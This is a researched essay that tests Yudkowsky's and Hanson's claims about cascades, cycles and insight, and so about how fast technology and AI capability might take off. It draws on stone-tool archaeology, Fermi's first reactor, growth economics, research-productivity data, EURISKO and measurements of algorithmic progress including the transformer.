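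The date is also uncertain. Paige's dissertation had only 12 tool-making sequences from before about 770,000 years ago and 44 from after, and a larger sample is more likely to include a rare, complicated tool. In the raw data, the change to faster growth fell between 40,000 and 740,000 years ago. Paige then allowed for errors in dates and step counts, and used only about three of the later sequences at a time to match the sparse sampling of the older period. The range widened to almost the whole record, from the present back to 3.39 million years ago, although dates in the last million years still fitted best. Paige concluded that cumulative culture had evolved gradually.

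Some of the links between these inventions are fairly clear. Around this period, hominins began fixing stone blades to handles and using the resulting tools to cut logs for wooden structures, so the structures depended on the handled tools, which depended on the blades. Paige pictures toolmaking techniques as a branching tree, in which learning one technique opens a cluster of new branches. For example, once toolmakers knew how to shape a block of stone before striking flakes from it, they could make several new kinds of tool.

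But if the first stone tools started the cascade, the next big steps came much later. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* dates the first deliberately flaked tools to about 3.9 million years ago, some 3.3 million years before the rise that Paige and Perreault report. There is little sign that toolmakers repeatedly lost the basic skill and had to reinvent it. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest this. Something else must have been missing, perhaps better teaching, better hands or a larger brain.

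### Brains or culture?

Cumulative culture also suggests another explanation for the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Our ancestors may have needed only to become good enough at learning from one another, rather than to undergo a long chain of improvements to the brain. Knowledge could then pile up without much further genetic change. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if each generation passes on only one ten-thousandth of what it learns. The estimate depends on rough assumptions about how much a brain learns in a lifetime, but culture would still be much faster even if the figure were far too high.

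If this is right, comparing a modern human with a chimpanzee greatly exaggerates the difference between their brains, because the human has also inherited thousands of generations of discoveries. The later part of this history would then look more like a cycle, in which people use what they know to learn more and pass it on. But culture cannot be the whole explanation, since Gingerich finds that brains were already growing between 2 and 1.5 million years ago, when toolmaking was still fairly simple. The second period of growth began about 700,000 years ago, close to the rise in tool complexity. The simplest explanation is that larger brains and culture reinforced each other in this later period, but the dates are uncertain, so this is only a reasonable guess.

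*Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests another reason why the ability might have gone unused for so long. Natural selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation, even though their group may gain a great deal. Selection could therefore have favoured culture only weakly, despite its large potential benefits. A late jump would then fit Grace's guess that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most.

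### What would count against a cascade?

Yudkowsky conceded that predicting what will cascade seems very difficult, and that he had a sample of only one, human evolution. To know that one invention will open the way to five more, someone has to know a good deal about the other five. In the example with six improvements, the team has none on day 99 and only one on day 100, and no one can tell from that record whether the next will take 5 days or another 100.

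Cascades are almost too easy to see in hindsight, because any chronological list of inventions can be turned into a story in which each led to the next. Anyone who claims that a cascade occurred should therefore say which advance depended on which, and what evidence would show that it did not.

The case for a cascade would be weaker if a later link appeared before the one it supposedly needed, or in a place where the earlier one never existed. It would also be weaker if effort had risen as much as the number of inventions. Twenty times as many toolmakers might make twenty times as many inventions even if none of the inventions depended on the others. A shared cause would weaken the case too, for example if a colder climate independently led people to make better fires, clothes and shelters.

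These tests are hard to apply to Yudkowsky's chain, because nobody can date the first joke or the first political alliance. They work better for stone tools, which people can still make. Paige describes an experiment in which Moore and Perston removed flakes from stones at randomly chosen points, with some skill but no plan for the finished shape. They ended up with handaxes, and even with a simple version of a stone shaped in advance to yield a particular flake. Toolmakers could therefore have produced at least the simplest form of such a stone without first learning to plan several steps ahead, which an archaeologist might have assumed was necessary.

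## Cycles: when output feeds back into input

A cycle feeds its output back in as input. For example, a sourdough baker saves a little of each day's dough to raise the next day's. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky treats a cycle as a very regular cascade. Because each round closely resembles the one before, we can use a single number to predict where the process is heading.

A process that does the same thing over and over can cause sudden change. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor.

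### Fermi's pile

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases two or three more neutrons. These may split other atoms, but many escape or are absorbed by something else first. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splittings that each splitting triggers. If 100 splittings lead to 90 more, k is 0.9 and the chain reaction is dying out.

In November 1942 a team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi began stacking graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Graphite slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235, the rare kind of uranium atom that keeps the reaction going. Each new layer raised k because a smaller share of the neutrons escaped from a larger pile. Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, held k below 1 while the team worked.

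The materials had reached this point by small steps. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) lists the values of k that Fermi's group calculated from smaller test piles, assuming a pile so large that no neutrons escaped. The first test pile of 1942 gave 0.87. Removing the iron cans that held the uranium helped raise k to 0.918, and purer uranium took it just past 1 that summer. By November, several piles had reached about 1.04.

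On 2 December the team removed all but one of the cadmium strips and began pulling out the last one in stages. Each time, the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. In mid-afternoon he ordered the strip out another foot and said that this time the count would keep climbing, which it did.

Some details in Yudkowsky's account need qualifying. He writes that Fermi calculated k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. Fermi's report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), gives the critical point as about layer 56 and confirms that the team stopped at 57. The figure of 1.0006 for k also comes from Fermi, but it applies to the pile with all the cadmium removed. If part of the last strip was still inside during the first run, k was slightly lower.

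Yudkowsky also writes that the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi reports that it doubled about every minute with the cadmium out, and that the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. Relaxation time normally means the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). DOE's *Reactor Kinetics Summary* calls this the reactor period. Growth by a factor of e in two minutes means doubling in about 83 seconds. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, explains relaxation time as the time to double, and the two-minute figure may come from confusing the two.

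The length of the run is the least certain detail. Yudkowsky gives 28 minutes, which matches the main text of the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). There the reaction starts at 3:25 and stops at 3:53, but a footnote puts the official start at 3:36, which would shorten the run to 17 minutes. Argonne National Laboratory's *Piglet and the Pumpkin Field* says the pile first reached a self-sustaining reaction at 3:53, after 28 minutes, and Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says it ran for four and a half minutes.

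The pile's intensity appears not to have doubled every minute, or even every two minutes, for 28 minutes. Doubling every minute would have multiplied it by about 270 million, and doubling every two minutes by about 16,000. Fermi's formula for converting neutron counts into power implies that the pile was already producing about three thousandths of a watt at layer 54, and the first run ended at about half a watt. If the run began near the layer 54 level, the intensity grew only about 175-fold, or between seven and eight doublings. Either the growth was slower for much of the time or the run was shorter than 28 minutes.

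### Below and above k = 1

Uranium atoms occasionally split by themselves, so a pile always has a small supply of new neutrons. Suppose this supply adds S neutrons per generation, or round of the cycle. If there are N neutrons now, the next generation will have kN + S.

Suppose k is 0.5 and S is 100. Starting from nothing, the pile has 100 neutrons, then 150, then 175, then 187.5, and gradually approaches 200. In general, for any k below 1, the number settles at

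S ÷ (1 − k)

The multiplier 1 ÷ (1 − k), which *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) also gives, is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and about 1,667 when k is 0.9994. When k is exactly 1, the number of neutrons in the pile grows by S every generation without levelling off. When k is above 1, the number grows exponentially, and at k = 1.0006 it eventually doubles about every 1,155 generations (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006).

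The table shows how many neutrons each pile would have if it started with none and received one per generation from outside the cycle.

| k | After 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9994 | 97 | 752 | 1,663 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.0006 | 103 | 1,370 | about 670,000 |

After 100 generations the three piles are nearly indistinguishable. After 10,000, the first has almost stopped growing and the third has 400 times as many neutrons as the first. The eventual outcome changes abruptly at k = 1, but the speed of growth changes smoothly near that threshold. In Fermi's pile, the relaxation time was about four hours when one of the cadmium strips was a centimetre beyond the critical position, and it became shorter as the strip moved farther out.

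When a cycle crosses the threshold, a quantity that would have leveled off instead keeps growing until something runs out or somebody stops it. Crossing the threshold therefore changes the growth rate but need not cause a jump in level at that moment.

Measurements on the plateau below the threshold can also give warning of the jump. As the pile grew, Fermi's team measured the neutron activity near its centre with a piece of indium foil. The reading rose from 42 counts a minute at layer 15 to 1,360 at layer 45 and 12,400 at layer 54. A curve this steep is hard to extend by eye, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading, which gave a number that would fall to zero when k reached 1. This number was 390 at layer 15, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54, and a straight line through the last two points reaches zero just before layer 56. A line through the earlier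 points for layers 15 and 36 gives a rougher estimate of about layer 49.

The inventors in the six-improvement cascade had no such warning. Fermi knew from theory which quantity to plot, and the process was regular enough for the theory to work.

### Why the pile grew slowly

When an atom splits, most of the neutrons it releases, called prompt neutrons, come out almost instantly. The fragments release a few more later, called delayed neutrons. For uranium-235, these make up only 0.65% of the total, according to *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*. Half of the slowest group take more than 55 seconds to appear.

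The small share of delayed neutrons greatly slows the reaction. A prompt neutron in a graphite pile has a lifetime of roughly a thousandth of a second. If all neutrons were prompt, the 1,155 generations needed for each doubling would take little more than a second. But the delayed neutrons take about 13 seconds on average to appear, which raises the average lifetime of all neutrons, counting the delay, to about 0.085 seconds. Each doubling therefore takes about 98 seconds. This is an approximation, because it replaces a wide range of delays with their average, but it is close to Fermi's figure.

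The chain reaction in Fermi's pile could not grow without delayed neutrons. Prompt neutrons alone would give the pile a k of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so the reaction would die out. At a total k of about 1.0065, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) explains that the neutron population above this second threshold doubles in a small fraction of a second, and that a nuclear weapon has to operate there. Fermi's pile was less than a tenth of the way from the first threshold, a k of 1, to the second.

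Other cycles can have similar delays. If a better machine tool helps to make better machine tools, but each new model takes three years to design and build, growth may be slow even when k is well above 1. k determines whether a cycle will sustain itself, but the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes.

Yudkowsky remarked that students in Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56. This is fair if nobody was monitoring the pile. If its power doubled every minute, it would rise from half a watt to a megawatt in about 21 minutes, unless heat slowed the reaction first. But even a careless crew would have had minutes to notice, and the likely disaster was a melted, radioactive pile. Reed explains that a reactor of this kind cannot explode like an atomic bomb.

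One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that Hanson would not have disputed anything the story established. The commenter noted that Fermi made a precise forecast from a powerful model, and that in this debate Hanson was the one forecasting from a model. Another commenter replied that Hanson's historical analogies were far looser than Fermi's physics, but added that Yudkowsky had not yet offered a model that would quantify his own forecast. Both points seem right. Fermi's pile proves that a regular process can have a sharp threshold, but it is no evidence that AI research is near one.

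### Feedback that runs down

Many processes feed back into themselves without leading to rapid growth. Yudkowsky's clearest example is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a computer and makes them run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so a programmer can run it on itself. The compiler then runs faster but still makes the same improvements, so running it on itself a second time normally changes nothing.

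Yudkowsky then imagined a compiler that always runs out of time before it has tried every improvement. If the first run makes it 20% faster, it can do 20% more optimizing in the same time, so the next version is 24% faster than the original. The two after that are 24.8% and 24.96% faster. The compiler's output feeds back into its input, as in a pile, but each gain leads to another only a fifth as large, so the total gain levels off at 25%. The formula for a pile below the threshold gives the same limit, with S equal to 20% and k equal to 0.2, since 20% ÷ (1 − 0.2) is 25%.

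Yudkowsky's other example came from a question Hanson asked about Douglas Engelbart, who pioneered the computer mouse. Engelbart planned to have a team build tools that would help it build better tools, and Hanson asked why he had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that a computer might give people a 10% advantage on various problems, but it did not help with much of the work of improving computers, and a mouse does not design better mice. If a 10% gain leads to a further gain of 1%, then 0.1%, and so on, the total is only about 11.1%. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an imaginary mouse that raised its inventor's IQ by one point with every click.

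Hanson thought a 10% gain was far too low for an office worker with modern computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the part of the gain that goes into making better tools. A computer may let someone calculate a thousand times faster without making them much better at inventing the next computer.

This reply is right about what matters, but it makes k depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose a better computer returns 0.4 of its value through chip design, 0.4 through software and 0.4 through the rest of the economy. None of these loops could sustain itself, but together they give a k of 1.2. Engelbart's team could benefit from only a little of what its ideas led to elsewhere, much as a small pile loses most of its neutrons. Even in the finished Chicago pile, leakage reduced k to 1.0006, from between 1.03 and 1.07 depending on the materials. An invention that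 could not sustain a cycle within one laboratory might still be part of one that spans a whole industry.

### Reinvestment

Investment is the most familiar economic cycle. Yudkowsky imagined someone who buys a $10,000 bond, collects $500 in interest each year and spends it. The bond raises the owner's income once, and it then stays the same. If the owner instead uses the interest to buy more bonds, the money grows exponentially.

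He suggested telling strong feedback from weak by giving the process an extra 10,000 dollars and seeing how its later growth changes. Someone who reinvests half of all income will gain a lead that keeps growing, whereas someone who buys one 100-dollar bond each year, whatever happens, will hardly be affected.

In December 2008 Yudkowsky applied the test to computer chips. He asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and guessed that the usual eighteen-month doubling time would stretch to perhaps nineteen months. A reader who had worked at Intel disagreed, explaining that engineers relied heavily on simulations and that the time needed to design a chip would depend closely on the computing power available. Yudkowsky replied that he had had no idea. The exchange shows how hard it is to judge the strength of a feedback loop from outside, even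 in a well-known industry.

Reinvesting in more of the same equipment eventually stops paying. A baker's second oven may double output, but the tenth will stand idle unless the baker hires more staff. Ovens also wear out, and at some point the extra bread from a new one barely covers the cost of replacing the old ones. Ideas have an advantage because ten thousand bakers can use one recipe at the same time and it never wears out. This is why economists who study long-run growth focus so much on research.

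### Ideas that help find ideas

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* complained that economics mostly treated improvements in productivity as something that arrived from outside, and asked for corrections. Readers pointed Yudkowsky to endogenous growth theory, which tries to explain such improvements within the economic model. A common equation in this field is

dA/dt = c × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is zero, each researcher adds the same amount however much people already know. A positive φ means that old ideas help people find new ones, as better microscopes help biologists. A negative φ means that progress makes further progress harder, perhaps because people found the easy ideas first.

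With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before. The threshold is φ = 1, where every doubling takes the same time and technology grows exponentially. At φ = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last, so progress continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. At φ = 1.5, each takes only about 0.7 times as long, and A follows a hyperbola, like the curve for battleship tonnage that reaches infinity in 1869.

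The next table starts technology at a level of 1, growing at 2% a year, and keeps the number of researchers fixed.

| φ | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 6.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 100 |

The last row would reach infinity after 100 years, so the pattern would have to end before then. As with the piles, the early figures are close together, so an economist with 25 years of slightly inaccurate data would struggle to tell these cases apart.

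Positive feedback is therefore not enough for runaway growth. When φ is 0.5, every discovery makes the next one easier, yet the growth rate still falls unless the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at n ÷ (1 − φ). With φ at 0.5 and 1% more researchers each year, technology grows 2% a year. Steady growth then depends on new researchers from outside the cycle, as a subcritical pile depends on stray neutrons.

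### When ideas make more people

For most of history, the supply of inventors may have depended on technology. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models a world in which each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas. Better technology lets the land feed more people, and the population grows until it reaches the new limit. The larger population then has more ideas.

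The extra loop can carry a process past the threshold even if φ is below 1. Suppose φ is 0.5, but the number of inventors rises in proportion to A. The product L × A^0.5 is then proportional to A^1.5, so growth accelerates. In Kremer's basic model, φ is 1 and the population's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back to one million BC. It fit them fairly well until about the 1960s, when the growth rate began to fall although the population was still rising. Kremer attributed the fall to people eventually becoming rich enough to have fewer children, which breaks the link from technology to population.

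He also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. The model predicts that regions with more people should advance faster, and the order in 1500 roughly matched this. The connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania's technology was simpler still, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

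This evidence fits a cycle but doesn't prove one. The early population figures are largely guesswork. There are only five regions, and they also differed in their crops and animals. Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people produced new designs a hundred times as fast, especially before writing let distant people share ideas. If he was right, the loop was weaker than Kremer assumed, although it could still have sped up growth.

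### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Modern data give a better estimate of φ, because statisticians record research spending. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, which they define as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If φ were 1, research productivity would stay constant.

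Research productivity has fallen in almost every area studied. Between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, research effort in the United States rose about 23-fold, but productivity growth roughly halved, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41. The density of transistors on computer chips kept growing by about 35% a year, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for crop yields and medical advances.

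Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year while transistor density grew by 35% a year, so φ is roughly 1 − 6.8/35, or 0.8. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of density would take only about 15% longer than the last. For the whole US economy, the same calculation gives a φ of around −2, so each doubling of productivity would take about eight times as long as the one before.

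These figures may exaggerate how much harder ideas have become to find. Some researchers duplicate one another's work, so a 23-fold increase in effort may have produced a much smaller increase in useful searching. Official statistics also miss some of the benefits of new products. The figures are still strong evidence against the model in which a constant research effort keeps technology growing at a constant rate. Over the past century, the research cycle seems to have needed ever more people and money to keep growth steady. But Bloom and colleagues measured human research, and the number of human researchers doesn't rise automatically with each discovery. Their results don't show what would happen if research began to produce its own researchers, as it once did through population growth in Kremer's model.

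### Does research have a k?

Nobody can make the same discovery twice, so it is doubtful that research is a cycle at all. Neutrons split one atom after another in much the same way, but a mathematician who has invented calculus has to work on something else. Yudkowsky accepted that a programmer cannot keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, and that a self-improving AI would not follow the almost perfectly smooth exponential curve of a uranium pile. But he thought that if improvements triggered further improvements regularly enough, one could look at the process as a whole and ask what k was on average.

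The pile's k is an average too. Some neutrons escape, some are absorbed, and a few split an atom that releases three more. The average is reliable because there are so many neutrons. Even at half a watt, Fermi's pile was splitting about 16 billion atoms a second. Research has far fewer events, and they vary enormously in importance. Suppose ten discoveries lead to twelve more, giving a k of 1.2. If one of the original ten led to nine of the twelve, the remaining nine led to only three, a k of 0.33. Anyone measuring k for research would also have to decide whether a faster sorting method and the theory of evolution each count as one discovery.

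A more serious difficulty is that k may change as research proceeds. Bloom and colleagues' results suggest that discoveries often become harder as more are made, whereas uranium-235 atoms do not become harder to split as others split, at least until the fuel runs low. An average k from the last fifty years may therefore be too high for the next fifty. It could also be too low, if a new method makes discoveries easier.

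Yudkowsky's average is still useful because it directs attention to how much of each improvement goes into making further improvements. The growth equation does something similar without counting discoveries one by one. But a field with few discoveries could have an average above 1 and still stall by chance. Suppose each discovery leads to 1.2 others on average, with the actual number varying as counts of independent random events do. A line of research that starts from one discovery would then have about a 69% chance of eventually dying out, compared with about 2% if it started from ten.

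## Insight: knowledge that cheapens many problems at once

An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, makes many problems easier to solve. A cook who learns that a roast is ready when its centre reaches a certain temperature no longer needs trial and error for each new cut of meat, and so can make more good dishes in the same time. An insight makes the search for solutions more efficient, unlike a cascade, which moves from one solution to the next, or a cycle, which repeats.

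Yudkowsky noted in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that insights have often led to further insights but "don't quite cycle", since nobody can make the same discovery twice.

### Paying first and saving later

Suppose a field has 1,000 problems, each of which takes 10 units of effort to solve, and its researchers can put in 100 units a year. If they work through the problems one at a time, they solve 10 a year and finish in 100 years. Now suppose that an insight would reduce the effort per problem to 1 unit, but finding it takes 2,000 units. Researchers who look for the insight first spend 20 years on it and solve no problems in that time. They then solve 100 problems a year and finish in year 30.

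In year 20, the researchers who ignored the insight have solved 200 problems and their rivals have solved none. The rivals overtake them a little over two years later, without any change in effort. An observer who counted only solved problems would not have seen this coming.

A real field would probably divide its effort. If half goes towards the insight, the researchers solve 5 problems a year for 40 years and then 100 a year. In the first year after the insight they make 20 years of progress at the old rate, a discontinuity of 19 years. But only 800 problems remain, so they run out in eight years. An insight changes the growth rate only until its class of problems is solved, and a field needs new problems or another insight to sustain the faster rate.

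The investment pays only if the class is large enough. The insight saves 9 units per problem, so it recovers its cost of 2,000 units after about 222 problems. It also has to exist. After 15 years without a result, the researchers may be five years from success or at a dead end. If they know they will have wasted the 2,000 units should the insight turn out not to exist, the gamble is worth taking only when its chance of success is above 22%. (The expected total cost is 12,000 units minus 9,000 times the chance of success, compared with 10,000 for solving the problems directly.)

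### Calculus, addition and the ribosome

Yudkowsky's main example is calculus, the mathematics of rates of change and accumulated totals. The area under the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Archimedes found an equivalent result for parabolas, but his ingenious geometric argument was little help with most other curves. Calculus has one rule that gives the area under y = xⁿ over the same interval as 1/(n + 1) for every positive n, and closely related rules give speeds, volumes and orbits.

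Newton used calculus to study gravity, but it works just as well on problems unrelated to gravity. For Yudkowsky, this makes it an insight. Someone who understands why an idea works can separate it from the case where it first appeared. Yudkowsky saw further steps of the same kind in the idea of using mathematics to describe the physical world, which is broader than calculus, and in mathematics as a whole, which is broader than physics.

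He contrasted this with a parable about creatures that evolve arithmetic one case at a time. They first evolve the ability to add 5, which helps them survive. Later they evolve a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually they have so many special cases that a general ability to add would hardly help, so they never evolve it.

If the field has already solved 850 of the 1,000 problems the slow way, the remaining 150 will take 1,500 units, less than the insight alone would take. Piecemeal progress can thus remove the reason to look for a general method. The creatures would be worse off without that method only if their environment changed and they faced new sums.

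Yudkowsky suggested that humans may have a real ability of this sort, since most people can recognize four objects at a glance but need a moment for seven. A reader replied that chimpanzees seem to manage six or seven, though only in small studies. If that is right, chimpanzees can recognize slightly more numbers at a glance than humans, who can use counting as a general method.

Yudkowsky thought evolution's nearest equivalent to an insight was the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions. The first ribosomes could have built a far wider range of proteins than they did, so a new protein required only a new instruction, with no new machinery. He thought the learning rules in nerve cells might be similar, because natural selection seems to have reused them for many new purposes.

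Human insight differs from the ribosome in two ways. First, the ribosome made each new protein easier to try, but evolution still had to try them, whereas someone who knows calculus can often work out the answer without trial and error. Second, researchers can deliberately look for a general method and work on it for 20 years before it becomes useful, but natural selection cannot favour a trait because it will be useful later. Each step towards the ribosome had to be useful, or at least harmless, when it appeared, so the enormous range of proteins it can make was a side effect.

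### Why EURISKO ran out of steam

Yudkowsky cited EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, as his evidence that self-improvement needs insight. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had used hundreds of hand-written rules of thumb to look for interesting mathematical ideas. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, AM rediscovered prime numbers starting from set theory. EURISKO applied the same method to the rules themselves, so it could use its rules to find new ones, including rules for finding rules. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and arrived at a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes.

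Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, Lenat gave the program descriptions of 146 concepts, from basic ones such as "acceleration" to particular weapons. He left it running at night and checked it in the morning. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write that he sometimes removed errors and unpromising rules or added rules of his own. Using fleets designed this way, he won the national championship two years in a row, even though the organisers changed the rules in between.

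But EURISKO did not keep improving. Yudkowsky thought that each improvement led to too few others or, in terms of Fermi's pile, that k was below 1. The program changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules, with no abstract understanding of why a good rule was good. It could rewrite more of itself than a human can, but it still had to search for improvements one small step at a time.

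Lenat instead concluded that researchers overrated the importance of design in AI programs, and that EURISKO had stalled because it had too little knowledge of the world. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a program had enough to learn the rest by reading and asking questions. Hanson found this reasonable, and pointed out that if design matters less than Lenat's critics believed, a better design is also less likely to produce a sudden leap.

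Four decades of work on Cyc did not produce a general intelligence. Language models have since learned a vast amount from ordinary text, which Hanson had expected to be harder for machines to use than Cyc's tidy database. Lenat seems to have been right that a program needs to know a great deal, and Yudkowsky right that people should not have to type it in. We still don't know why EURISKO stalled. It was only one program, running on the computers of its day, and it is hard to tell how much it achieved without Lenat's help. His source code has turned up in public archives, so others may be able to test both explanations.

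### How broad are most insights?

Hanson accepted that insights exist but replied that they vary enormously in scope. He guessed that their scope follows something like a power law, with many narrow insights and a few broad ones. In his view, a broad insight gives a lasting advantage, while a narrow one is useful only as long as people care about its subject.

Under a power law, the share of items larger than some size x is proportional to

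x^(−α)

where α is the tail index. The smaller it is, the more common the giants are. With α at 4, items ten times as large are 10,000 times as rare. With α at 0.7, they are only five times as rare. Hanson's guess is therefore compatible with quite different histories. If α is high, many modest insights add up to fairly steady progress. If it is low, a single insight may matter more than all the others together, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

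Nobody has measured the scope of insights directly, but economists have measured the importance of patents. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2004) measures it by citations from later patents and by monetary value. The citation counts came from large European and American datasets and a small one on medical scanners, and gave an α between 3 and 5. The monetary values came from Dutch and British patent holders' own valuations and from Harvard University's licence income, and gave an α of about 0.7.

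With an index of 0.7, the most valuable patent in a sample ten times as large would typically be worth about 27 times as much, so the average value would keep rising as more data came in. Mathematically, the distribution has no finite average. An economist who had studied a thousand such patents could not safely predict the total value of the next thousand, because it would depend mainly on one or two of them.

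Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the distribution. Silverberg and Verspagen found that most of the data looked lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the values form a bell curve, and that only the very largest values were more common than a lognormal would predict. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel had reported in 1997 that a lognormal was the best fit even for the most valuable patents in a survey of German patent holders. Very large values are still much more common under a lognormal than under a bell curve, but the average is always finite.

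Citations are probably closer than earnings to what Hanson meant by scope. A patent on one drug may earn a fortune while solving a single problem, whereas a patent that hundreds of later inventors cite has presumably helped with many. Very broad inventions are rare when measured by citations, which favours Hanson's view. However, nobody can patent pure mathematics, so the data leave out calculus and probably most of the broadest insights.

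### Large and infrequent improvements

Algorithms, the step-by-step methods that computers follow, offer a better test. A faster algorithm reduces the computation needed for every instance of a problem at once, and researchers can calculate by how much. For *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson collected algorithms for 113 problems from 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers.

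About half of the problems had seen little or no improvement, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Most of the gains came in steps. After the first algorithm for a problem, researchers had found an average of only 1.44 better ones, often decades apart.

One of the largest improvements was in search trees, which arrange data so that the items people want most often are the quickest to find. With the obvious method, the number of steps needed to find the best tree grows exponentially with the number of items. If each extra item doubles the work, 100 items require about 10^30 steps, which no computer could complete. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method whose work grows with the cube of the number of items, so 100 items require about a million steps. T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker found a much faster one the same year, and as of 2021 no exact method had improved on its growth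 rate.

Knuth's method used dynamic programming, in which a computer saves the answers to small parts of a problem so it works each one out only once. The technique also transformed other problems on the list, so it is a broader insight than any single algorithm based on it.

These results may exaggerate how uneven progress is. Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the rate at which the worst-case work grows with the size of the problem. This rate can change only in steps, and the method leaves out smaller gains, such as making an existing algorithm 10% faster every year. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found mostly small improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve from year to year. Both findings can be right if broad insights are rare and there is a lot of useful tuning between them.

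Better algorithms can also become more valuable long after their discovery. For finding the closest match to an item in a collection, the best algorithm is about 15 times faster than the first one with 100 items and about four million times faster with 100 million. Someone who tested both on a small collection in the early days of computing would have seen a useful but not revolutionary improvement.

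### The transformer

One reader of the 2008 debate asked Yudkowsky for evidence that insight applies to building intelligent machines. The strongest candidate since then is the transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017 and which is the design behind modern language models. The leading earlier design, the LSTM, processes text one word at a time, while a transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once.

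Researchers measure such an improvement by how much less computing power, or compute, a developer needs to train an equally good model. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible. They trained small models with and without individual improvements and compared how much compute each version needed.

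Most of the improvements were minor, and few came close to doubling efficiency. Their gains also overlapped, so a small model with all the improvements, including the transformer, was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

The transformer was different because its advantage grew with compute. It needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the much larger models of 2023. They did the same for Chinchilla scaling, the idea that developers with more compute should increase training data as fast as model size. Many had been putting too much of their compute into making models larger.

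| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The gains multiply to roughly 3,400, and each share is a fraction of the logarithm of that product. On these figures, two ideas account for 88% of the progress, as we would expect if a few broad insights dominate.

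Yet transformers did not cause a sudden jump in 2017. The compute used for leading models was growing about fourfold each year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this growth alone would raise a transformer's advantage over an LSTM by about 63% a year, or slightly more than double it with every tenfold increase in compute. Methods would therefore seem to improve rapidly and steadily when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an earlier transformer. In the example with 1,000 problems, the insight delivers its full benefit on the day the researchers find it, but a single insight whose benefit depends on scale can look like years of smooth improvement.

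These figures depend on a bold extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments used at most a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which their results are extrapolated. A small error in the slope would greatly change the figures. Gundlach and colleagues concede that researchers have spent far more time learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap.

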